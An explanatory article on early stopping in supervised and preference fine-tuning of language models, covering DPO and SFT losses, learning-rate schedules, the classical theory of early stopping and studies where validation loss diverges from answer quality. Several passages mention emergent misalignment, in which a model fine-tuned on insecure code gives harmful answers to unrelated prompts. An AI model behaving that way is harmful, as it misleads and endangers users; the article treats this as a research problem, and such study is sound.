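# Early stopping in preference and supervised fine-tuning: overfitting, behaviour and internal representations

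## Fine-tuning, training steps and what it means to stop early

Early stopping means ending a model's training, or keeping an earlier saved copy of the model, before the error on the training data has fallen as low as it would go. Engineers have long used it against overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more and more closely but does worse on new ones. For large language models, the question of when to stop arises in fine-tuning, a further round of training, much shorter than the original, that adapts a general model to a particular task or style. The problems that early stopping protects against in fine-tuning depend on how the training works and on which of at least four meanings of "overfitting" is intended.

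### Pretraining and demonstrations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it produces an answer one token at a time from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in the network. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text.

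People with many different aims and levels of skill wrote the text used for pretraining. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should follow the rarer good examples when it writes its own code. On this view, fine-tuning mostly selects among things the pretrained model can already do.

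Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the selection with demonstrations. Suppose that a shop wants an assistant for its customers. One demonstration might consist of the prompt "Can I return a kettle I have already used?" and the answer "Yes, if it is faulty. Tell me when you bought it and what went wrong." The model trains to reproduce the answer when it receives the prompt; the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as imitation of preselected examples. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

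$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before that. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities the model gives with those weights. A demonstrated token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The sum usually covers only the answer and leaves out the prompt's tokens, as in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a study of fine-tuning on deliberately bad examples.

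The SFT loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the exact wording of the demonstration. Assigning probability to an equally good answer in other words does not lower the loss. Once the model gives every demonstrated token a high probability, the loss can fall further only if the model becomes even more confident in those tokens.

### Preference pairs

Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers. A preference pair for the kettle question contains the helpful answer and a worse one, such as "See section 4 of our terms." A person or another model has marked the helpful answer as better, so it is called the chosen answer and the other is called the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues note that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

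The older way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. They also want it to stay near its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers of the kind it has seen. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. For one prompt it is

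$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

with the sum running over all possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If only two answers were possible, and training moved the model from an even split to 90 per cent against 10, it would be about 0.37.

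RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that awkward term cancels, and with it goes the need for a separate reward model. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for the ratio between the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss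 is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "win"), the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "lose"), and $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer.

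This loss falls when the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, rises compared with the rejected answer's. It can therefore fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

A small calculation shows the effect of $\beta$. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are the same, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1, but to 0.41 with $\beta$ at 0.5. With a high $\beta$, a modest change in the probabilities thus achieves much of the possible reduction in loss, and the pressure to change them further fades. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, accordingly treats values near 2 as conservative and values near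 0 as aggressive. It recommends starting at about 1, although its worked example uses 0.1, which is also the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

Each pair also changes the model's weights in proportion to how badly the model currently ranks its two answers, so pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues think this weighting is important. When they trained a model without it, raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones, some of its summaries of forum posts degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times. A pair's weighting never quite reaches zero, however, so the DPO loss has no finite point at which it stops falling.

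The DPO loss contains no separate term for the KL divergence. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. To know how far a run has drifted, researchers have to measure the divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues did every 100 updates in one experiment.

Developers often run the two kinds of fine-tuning in sequence. OpenAI advises running SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO, saying that DPO then needs smaller changes to the weights and is less prone to overfitting.

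### Steps, epochs and the size of an update

Training processes the examples in groups called batches. For each batch, the computer calculates the loss, works out which direction to shift each weight to lower the loss, and then shifts all the weights a little. Each such update is a step (an "iteration" in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*). The learning rate is the number that scales the shift. In Google's example, a rate of 0.3 adjusts the weights three times as strongly as a rate of 0.1. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step.

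Step counts are misleading unless they are converted to epochs, or passes through the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein ran supervised fine-tuning on 5,400 examples of code in batches of 128, so an epoch took 43 steps. After only 40 steps, the model had seen nearly every example once. With batches of 8, an epoch on the same data would take 675 steps. OpenAI's worked example of DPO has only 400 training pairs, but it takes 100 steps because it uses batches of 8 and runs for two epochs.

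Steps are also not all equal, because most runs change the learning rate during training. By default, Rafailov and colleagues raise it from zero to its full value over the first 150 steps of DPO. A run stopped at step 43 would have applied about as much total learning rate as six steps at the full value. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of how to keep harmful behaviour from spreading during fine-tuning, uses two different schedules. In its one-epoch runs, the learning rate falls linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, while in its runs of several epochs it stays at 3.75 × 10⁻⁵. The average over the first epoch is the same, but by the end of that epoch the weights in the one-epoch run have almost stopped changing, while those in the longer run are still changing at their usual pace.

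Many fine-tuning experiments, including Schreiber and Goldstein's, also leave the original weights unchanged. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 32, which Schreiber and Goldstein used, means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This makes checkpoints small, and removing the added matrices restores the starting model exactly.

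### Looking inside the model

Loss and answer quality both describe a model's output, but some of the evidence on early stopping concerns the model's internal representations. As text passes through the network, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A representation is a pattern in these activations that encodes information about the input, such as the language of a sentence or whether a request is dangerous.

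A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one such piece of information from the activations. Researchers might record the activations for a thousand harmless and a thousand dangerous requests, train the classifier to tell the two apart, and test it on new requests. If it succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form. A standing weakness of the method is that this doesn't establish whether the model uses the information when composing an answer. Researchers can run a probe on successive checkpoints to see whether a representation survives fine-tuning and when it shifts.

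### Two forms of early stopping

Google's glossary defines early stopping as ending training before the training loss finishes decreasing, when the loss on examples held out from training (the validation loss) starts to rise. In fine-tuning, the term has come to cover other signals too. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, look for the last checkpoint before their model starts answering unrelated prompts in a measurably more harmful way than a comparison model. In all these uses, further training could still have lowered the training loss. It is often unclear where that loss would have bottomed out because, as Google warns, it can stay flat for many steps and then start to fall again.

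In one form of early stopping, the developer fixes a small number of steps or epochs in advance, so nobody needs to watch the run. An ordinary one-epoch fine-tune counts if a second epoch would have lowered the training loss further, even if nobody involved would think of it as stopping early.

The other form is to train for longer, save checkpoints and then keep one from before the end. For one of their comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. Schreiber and Goldstein chose checkpoints from within a single epoch of SFT. They report saving one every five steps, though the stopping points they list (8, 12, 24 and so on) fit a spacing of four.

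A checkpoint from partway through a long run will have different weights from a model trained in a shorter run with the same number of steps, because the learning rate follows a different schedule. If the rate falls linearly to zero over 43 steps, it is still above half its initial value at step 20, whereas in a run planned for 20 steps it would have reached zero by then. A good result for the checkpoint therefore does not guarantee one for the short run. When a checkpoint is chosen because it scored best of many on a given test, its score is also partly due to luck, so a fair estimate of its quality needs fresh examples. Choosing a checkpoint also requires access to the checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein had none for OpenAI's GPT-4o and lowered the learning rate instead.

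### Four things called overfitting

In the classical sense, a model overfits when its validation loss rises while its training loss keeps falling. In preference fine-tuning, the word often refers to over-optimisation, which *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes as continued progress on the training loss while the answers stop improving or even become worse than the initial model's. Forgetting is the loss, during fine-tuning, of general abilities the model already had, such as arithmetic in a model fine-tuned only on customer service. Unwanted behaviour can also spread beyond the training task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

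These may begin at different steps. Barla and colleagues consider validation loss an unreliable signal for stopping DPO because it is only a rough proxy for the quality of the model's answers.

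## Why fewer training steps can limit overfitting

The classical argument for early stopping concerns the first kind of overfitting, a rising validation loss. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method of lowering the loss, fits some patterns in the training data much faster than others, and the patterns it fits slowly tend to contain most of the noise. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace early stopping to work in applied mathematics from 1974 and its use in neural networks to 1989. They analyse linear regression, which is far simpler than fine-tuning a language model but has an exact formula for the effect of every step.

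### Strong patterns come first

Suppose a shop trains a linear model to predict the scores customers give its replies. The model multiplies each feature of a reply by a weight and adds the results. One feature is +1 if the reply answers the question directly and −1 if it doesn't, with half the replies in each group. Another is 1 for the 1% of replies that mention a certain brand of kettle and 0 for the rest. The two features are uncorrelated, all weights start at zero, and the loss is half the mean squared error.

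The strength of a pattern, $\lambda$, is the average square of its feature over the training data. That gives 1 for direct answers and 0.01 for the brand. (When features are correlated, the patterns are combinations of features, the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the strengths are its eigenvalues.) For each pattern, the slope of the loss equals $\lambda$ times the gap between the current weight and the weight that fits the training data best. A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore closes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the gap. After $t$ steps the share of the pattern that the model has learned is

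$$q_t = 1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, each step closes half of the remaining gap for direct answers but only 0.5 per cent of the remaining gap for the brand. After 10 steps, the model has learned 99.9 per cent of the direct-answer pattern and about 5 per cent of the brand pattern. It has learned 39 per cent of the brand pattern after 100 steps and 99 per cent after 1,000.

Weak patterns are also the ones that noise distorts most. Among 1,000 replies only ten mention the brand, so two unusually cross customers can shift its best-fitting weight a long way. Let $b$ be the true weight, $n$ the number of examples and $v$ the variance of the random part of the scores. The expected squared error in the learned weight, adapted to separate steps from the formula that Ali and colleagues give for continuous training, is

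$$(1-q_t)^2\,b^2 + q_t^2\,\frac{v}{n\lambda}$$

As training continues, the left-hand term (the part of the real effect that the model hasn't learned yet) shrinks, and the right-hand term (the noise that it has learned) grows. If mentioning the brand has no real effect ($b = 0$) and $v = 1$, the error in its weight is 0.0002 after 10 steps and 0.099 after 1,000. Stopping at step 10 keeps out more than 99 per cent of the noise and barely reduces how much of the strong pattern the model learns.

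Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, describe the same trade-off using two hypothetical training runs from the same starting point. One uses unlimited data and moves toward the true solution, while the other uses the actual sample and usually moves toward an overfitted one. The two runs stay close at first and then separate. The best stopping time balances the first run's remaining distance from the true solution against the gap between the two runs.

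The stopping rule allows more training steps as the number of examples grows. For targets of one moderate level of smoothness (roughly, where the truth lies mostly in strong patterns), the number of steps grows as the fourth root of the sample size, so ten thousand times as much data allows ten times as many steps. The rule depends on how smooth the target is, which a developer rarely knows.

### Rare but real, common but unwanted

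The update does not depend on whether a pattern is true, so early stopping can also keep a model from learning patterns worth learning. If the brand really does change scores, with $b = 1$, the error in its weight is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.10 after 1,000. A customer-service model stopped early might fail to learn from a handful of demonstrations about what to tell someone who smells gas.

Two patterns of equal strength may also need different stopping points. For the brand, minimising the error formula gives a best stopping time of about 480 steps if the true weight is 1, but about 19 if it is 0.1. Collecting more examples of the rare case raises $\lambda$, so the model learns the pattern sooner, and also reduces the noise in it.

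A strong unwanted pattern causes the opposite problem, because the model learns it early. In the example, a single step is enough to learn half of it. If every demonstration contains insecure code, or nearly every chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the classical argument gives no reason to expect the model to learn the habit late. Early stopping would then keep the fault and limit what the model learns from the rarer examples that might have corrected it. It can help with unwanted behaviour only when that behaviour is a weaker pattern than the task, for instance if a model learns to write the code long before it starts to behave differently elsewhere.

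### A pull towards the pretrained model

Another way to keep a model from fitting noise is to train to the end but add a penalty to the loss. An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$, where $w$ is the list of weights, $w_0$ their starting values and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this method ridge regression when $w_0$ is zero. With this penalty, the final model learns a share $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ of each pattern, which is again close to one for strong patterns and close to zero for weak ones.

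The two methods approximately match when $\alpha = 1/(\eta t)$. For a pattern the model has barely begun to learn, both shares are close to $\eta t \lambda$. With $\eta = 0.5$ as before, the shares compare as follows.

| Steps | Matching penalty $\alpha$ | Strong pattern: early stopping | Strong pattern: penalty | Weak pattern: early stopping | Weak pattern: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
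| 10 | 0.2 | 99.9% | 83% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 100% | 98% | 39% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 100% | 99.8% | 99% | 83% |

Early stopping separates the strong and weak patterns more sharply than the penalty does. At step 10, it has learned almost all of the strong pattern, while the penalty still holds back a sixth of it. Ali and colleagues also derive the penalty that exactly reproduces the result of stopping at each step. Its strength differs for each pattern, and at step 10 of this example it is about 200 times as strong for the weak pattern as for the strong one.

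They prove that, for very small steps, the expected error in the weights under early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that under the matching L2 penalty. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio peaked at 1.22 and was 1.004 when they compared the best stopping time with the best penalty. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, recovered the penalty by experiment in linear regression. The loss still has a slope when training stops, and they fitted the penalty whose slope would cancel it.

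Theorists differ in emphasis on whether early stopping or an explicit penalty is better. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that early-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor and is sometimes far better. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) describes a setting where the best penalty comes close to the optimum but the best stopping time usually cannot. These results are compatible because a method can be within a constant factor of the optimum and still fall short of it.

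In fine-tuning, $w_0$ is the pretrained model, so a pattern that training has not yet affected stays where pretraining left it, which may be much better than zero. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, derive an upper limit on how far the weights can move from $w_0$. Without a penalty, the limit rises in proportion to training time, and with one it levels off. A short run doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, because the limit applies only to the weights, and a small movement in an influential direction can change the output probabilities a great deal.

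### How the premises fare in fine-tuning

The argument relies on a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), plain gradient descent over the whole data set, a small fixed learning rate, and noise that causes error mainly in the data's weak patterns. None of these assumptions fits the fine-tuning of a large network well.

The similarity between early stopping and a penalty does not depend on squared error. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares early stopping with a penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$ for any smooth convex loss. Measured from the starting point, the two solutions are at most 45 degrees apart, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. This match is loose, but it holds at every stopping time.

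The same paper gives a stronger reason to stop early when the loss is logistic, as it is in DPO. A linear model with more adjustable weights than training examples can match every training label, including the noisy ones. Its loss then keeps falling as its weights grow without limit, and it becomes ever more confident, even about labels that were set by chance. Wu and colleagues prove that if training never stops, the model's expected loss on new data goes to infinity, whereas with a well-chosen stopping time it approaches the best possible value as the amount of data grows. They choose that time using the true weights, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it. A language model trained with DPO is not linear, but its loss also keeps falling as it becomes more confident in the training labels.

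Non-convexity is a more serious objection. In a neural network the features change during training, so a pattern that starts weak can become strong, and a formula with a fixed $\lambda$ no longer applies. However, fine-tuning sometimes changes a network so little that a linear approximation around the pretrained weights still works. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* on 14 language tasks, using models that fill in a missing word. When a suitable prompt turned the task into filling a blank, training often followed the linear approximation. These were supervised classification tasks, which are very different from training on full written answers or preference pairs. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, and their bound on the approximation's error grows with training time, so the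 classical argument is most reliable early in a run.

Most developers also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to its recent gradients, the slopes of the loss. According to Malladi and colleagues, Adam behaves early in training much like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. In the shop example, plain gradient descent moves the weight for direct answers up to a hundred times as fast as the weight for the brand, if both have the same distance to go. Sign descent moves them equally fast, which would remove the delay the argument depends on. In a large network, many patterns share each weight and the strong ones will usually determine the sign, so some of the delay probably remains, though no formula as simple as $q_t$ describes how much.

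The matching penalty also depends on the optimiser. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the link with L2 penalties to mirror descent, a family of methods that measure distance in other ways, where the penalty depends on the distance measure. Sign descent has a cruder limit, since no weight can move more than $\eta t$ from its starting value in $t$ steps. Changing the optimiser therefore preserves closeness to the pretrained model better than it preserves the clean separation of strong from weak signals, although noise between batches can make weights drift even where there is nothing to learn.

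The formula above covers errors that are independent from one example to the next. It doesn't cover a bias that all the annotators share, and training on more of their judgements only reinforces that bias. Fitting noise is sometimes harmless, even when the noise is independent. In benign overfitting, a model reproduces its noisy training data but still predicts well, because the noise is spread thinly over many weak patterns. Early stopping helps little in such cases. Malladi and colleagues observe that people can fine-tune a model with a hundred million weights on a couple of dozen examples without obvious overfitting. They regard the reason as poorly understood, but benign overfitting may be part of it.

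### Fewer steps or a lower learning rate

In the classical setting, how much the model learns depends mainly on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. With ten steps at a rate of 0.5, it learns 99.9 per cent of the strong pattern and 4.9 per cent of the weak one. With a hundred steps at 0.05, it learns 99.4 and 4.9 per cent. With ten steps at 0.05, it learns only 40 and 0.5 per cent, about the same as after a single step at 0.5.

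A higher learning rate can't substitute for more steps if the rate is too high. Once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 1 for the strongest pattern, each step overshoots the best-fitting weight, and above 2 the error grows from step to step. Below that range, if the rate changes during a run, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces $\eta t$. Yao and colleagues prove the same accuracy guarantee for several schedules of shrinking rates and find that only the stopping time differs. When their rule gives 10 steps at a constant rate, it gives 100 at a rate that shrinks as the inverse square root of the step number.

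Their result assumes that every step uses the whole data set. Fine-tuning runs often last about one epoch, and then stopping early uses less data than training longer at a lower learning rate. With 5,400 examples in batches of 128, four steps use only 512 examples. Training for the whole epoch at about a tenth of the rate moves the weights about as far in total but uses all 5,400, so the noise in any one example matters less. Yao and colleagues observe that when each example appears only once, lowering the rate does affect how strongly the method guards against noise. For a linear model trained in a single pass, Wu and colleagues find that one divided by the product of the rate and roughly the number of steps still acts as the penalty. They also show that either a single pass in small batches or repeated passes over the full data can be far better than the other, depending on the problem.

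With Adam, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps still limits how far the weights can move, at least early in training, while Adam resembles sign descent. A lower learning rate is therefore a reasonable substitute for early stopping when a developer has no access to checkpoints, as Schreiber and Goldstein had none with GPT-4o. Lowering the rate cannot separate two patterns that the model learns at the same speed, because it slows both equally.

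## Validation loss and the quality of answers

The classical rule is to stop training when the validation loss is lowest. In supervised fine-tuning, that point often comes within the first two epochs, yet the model's answers can keep improving well beyond it. The loss depends on how much probability the model gives to one reference answer, whereas a user sees only what the model writes.

### How loss and accuracy come apart

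Suppose a test has ten questions with two options each. A model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 on eight questions and 0.2 on the other two. Its mean loss is 0.50, and it gets eight questions right if it always picks the more probable option. After more training, it gives the right option 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on one. It now gets nine right, but its mean loss has risen to 0.70. A model that gave every option 0.5 would have a slightly lower loss, 0.69.

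Almost all of the mean loss of 0.70 comes from the one question on which the model is confidently wrong. If it had given the right option a probability of 0.05, it would still have got the question wrong, but its mean loss would have been 0.31. A rising validation loss can therefore mean that the model makes more mistakes, or that it makes fewer but with greater confidence. This confidence is a fault if a developer uses the probabilities, for instance to decide when to hand a customer over to a person. It matters much less if only the answer counts.

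Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in pretraining in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and tracked its loss on the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions. Once the model began to overfit, the loss rose on both, but more on the wrong options. The score depends only on which option has the lowest loss, so it could keep improving.

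Validation loss can be a poor guide to the quality of written answers for two more reasons. Like the training loss, it depends only on the probability the model gives the reference wording, so it can rise as the model comes to favour its own wording, even if its answers are just as good. The model is also given the reference text up to each token, so it never has to continue from its own words. You can see whether it repeats itself, becomes incoherent or fails to finish only when it writes a whole answer.

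### Training past the minimum

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the SFT models began to overfit by validation loss after one epoch, but that further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The researchers therefore trained for 16 epochs and used the reward model to choose the final checkpoint.

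In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations for 15 epochs. They found that perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, did not indicate the quality of the answers, and they picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), Carlsson, Liu and colleagues trained models on a small set of ordinary text passages until the training loss was close to zero. The validation loss became very high, but when the models wrote long passages by always choosing the most likely next token, human raters preferred the overfitted models' text to that of the original models.

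Unlike the papers above, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer with plenty of data should still repeat a small part of it. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before an answer.) The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained models on demonstrations of up to 10,000 tokens written by other models. Every run in their main comparison made 51,200 updates on one example at a time. Some runs used 51,200 examples once, while others used as few as 400 examples 128 times. Each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the set-up did not favour repetition.

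The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
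| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

As the number of epochs increased, Olmo3-7B's training loss approached zero, while its validation loss on 1,000 held-out demonstrations rose substantially. The model with the lowest validation loss was one of the least accurate.

Kopiczko and colleagues report that accuracy levels off once a model's top prediction matches nearly every token of its training examples. This fits the Olmo3-7B results well, but Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its peak accuracy between 8 and 128 epochs. Repetition may not explain the whole drop, because in this design more epochs always mean fewer unique examples.

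### Learning to finish

Much of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. The researchers cut answers off at 30,000 tokens and marked any answer without a conclusion as wrong. Averaged over the tests, models finished 24 per cent of their answers after one epoch of training and 89 per cent after 32.

Kopiczko and colleagues count finished and correct answers separately for Olmo3-7B on GPQA. The model finished 31 per cent of its answers after one epoch on 51,200 examples, 62 per cent after four epochs on 12,800, and 99 per cent after 16 epochs on 3,200. Of the finished answers, 43, 46 and 41 per cent were correct, so the improvement in the total score came entirely from finishing more often. The reasoning may still have improved somewhat, since the few answers that the one-epoch model finished may have been to easier questions. The counts are also only approximate evidence,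 because they give the 16-epoch model a total of 40.0 per cent, compared with 34.0 in the main results.

The validation loss hardly changes when a model learns to end its output. In a 5,000-token demonstration, raising the probability of the closing token from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the mean loss per token by only 0.0004. Slightly more overconfidence on the other 4,999 tokens would cancel out this decrease.

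Another experiment suggests the models were learning the form of a long answer more than its content. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. It then scored 40.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 29.3 per cent on GPQA, compared with 37.3 and 23.4 per cent after training on correct solutions. The researchers suggest the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems and so contained more demanding reasoning.

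Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from repetition in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to mathematics problems for 640 steps in batches of 32. The model scored 61.7 per cent on AIME 2024 after eight passes over about 2,500 examples, against 48.0 per cent after one pass over about 20,000. With repetition, it also scored higher on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit (63.4 against 59.8 per cent), but lower on one test of truthfulness (72.6 against 75.2 per cent).

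In Ren and colleagues' longer runs on the full set, several scores fell below those of the starting model before recovering and passing them. Responses tended to be longest when scores were lowest, often because the model kept exploring unproductive paths. Stopping during this dip would have given a worse model than not training at all or training for longer. But when the researchers doubled the usual learning rate, held it constant and trained for 16 epochs, performance eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

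### Customer tasks and general instructions

Most companies fine-tune models for narrower work than competition mathematics. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied four such tasks, labelled support, leasing, security and docs. The three work for Baseten, which builds and runs AI models for businesses, and the data came from its customers. To create each example, a model drafted an answer, an automated evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. The same evaluation was then used to score the fine-tuned models. A high score therefore shows that a model meets the criteria used to create its training data, but is not independent evidence that its answers are good. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and use IFEval as a separate check.

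They first tested whether a lower validation loss goes with better answers when training always lasts one epoch. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B a total of 224 times, on 5,000 examples each time, with different learning rates and batch sizes. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which trains all the original weights. For each model and method, the rank correlation between validation loss and judged quality was between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. Validation loss was therefore a useful guide to the best learning rate and batch size when the model, data set and training method stayed the same.

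Across model families, however, a lower loss did not always mean better answers. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, but the Llama answers scored worse. This comparison covered only nine models, so it gives little idea of how large the mismatch usually is, but it shows that a developer can't safely choose between two families by loss alone.

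Validation loss also no longer tracked the quality of answers when O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of epochs. They trained the two 8-billion-weight models and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, with a separate run and a full schedule for each number of epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case. By eight epochs it had risen by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks, and by still more for the smaller model, but the judged score on the customer's task held steady or rose.

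These two results are consistent if the loss is high for different reasons in each. Among one-epoch runs, a high loss probably means that a poor learning rate kept the model from learning the task. After eight epochs, the model has learned the task, and a high loss may mostly reflect its confidence in particular wordings.

In about half the cases, the extra epochs lowered scores on IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, which neither the validation loss nor the customer's evaluation measured. For Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning on the support task, the score dropped from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. O'Neill and colleagues give 0.78 for the untuned model. They say that fine-tuning at all generally causes most of the loss, but in this case nearly all of it came after the second epoch. They recommend about two epochs because of this loss, not because the task itself requires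 stopping there.

Two models with nearly the same validation loss can also differ greatly in how well they follow instructions. The example here is a single comparison between two runs of Qwen3-8B, each trained on the support task for eight epochs. The run with a constant learning rate had a validation loss of 0.13 and scored 0.15 on IFEval, which measures instruction following. The run with a falling learning rate had a slightly higher loss of 0.14 but scored 0.39.

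### When the lowest loss is a good guide

Validation loss was a better guide to answer quality in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026), a study of how to make a model's programs more varied. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for five different solutions to each programming problem and then fine-tuned it on its own solutions, both right and wrong. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the validation loss was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five.

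The measure of success was the probability that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem would be correct. It was 0.957 after the first epoch, 0.963 after the second and 0.955 after the third, so it was highest at the second epoch, where the loss was lowest. On MBPP+, another set of programming problems, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, and the probability was 0.884 after each of the first two epochs and 0.872 after the third.

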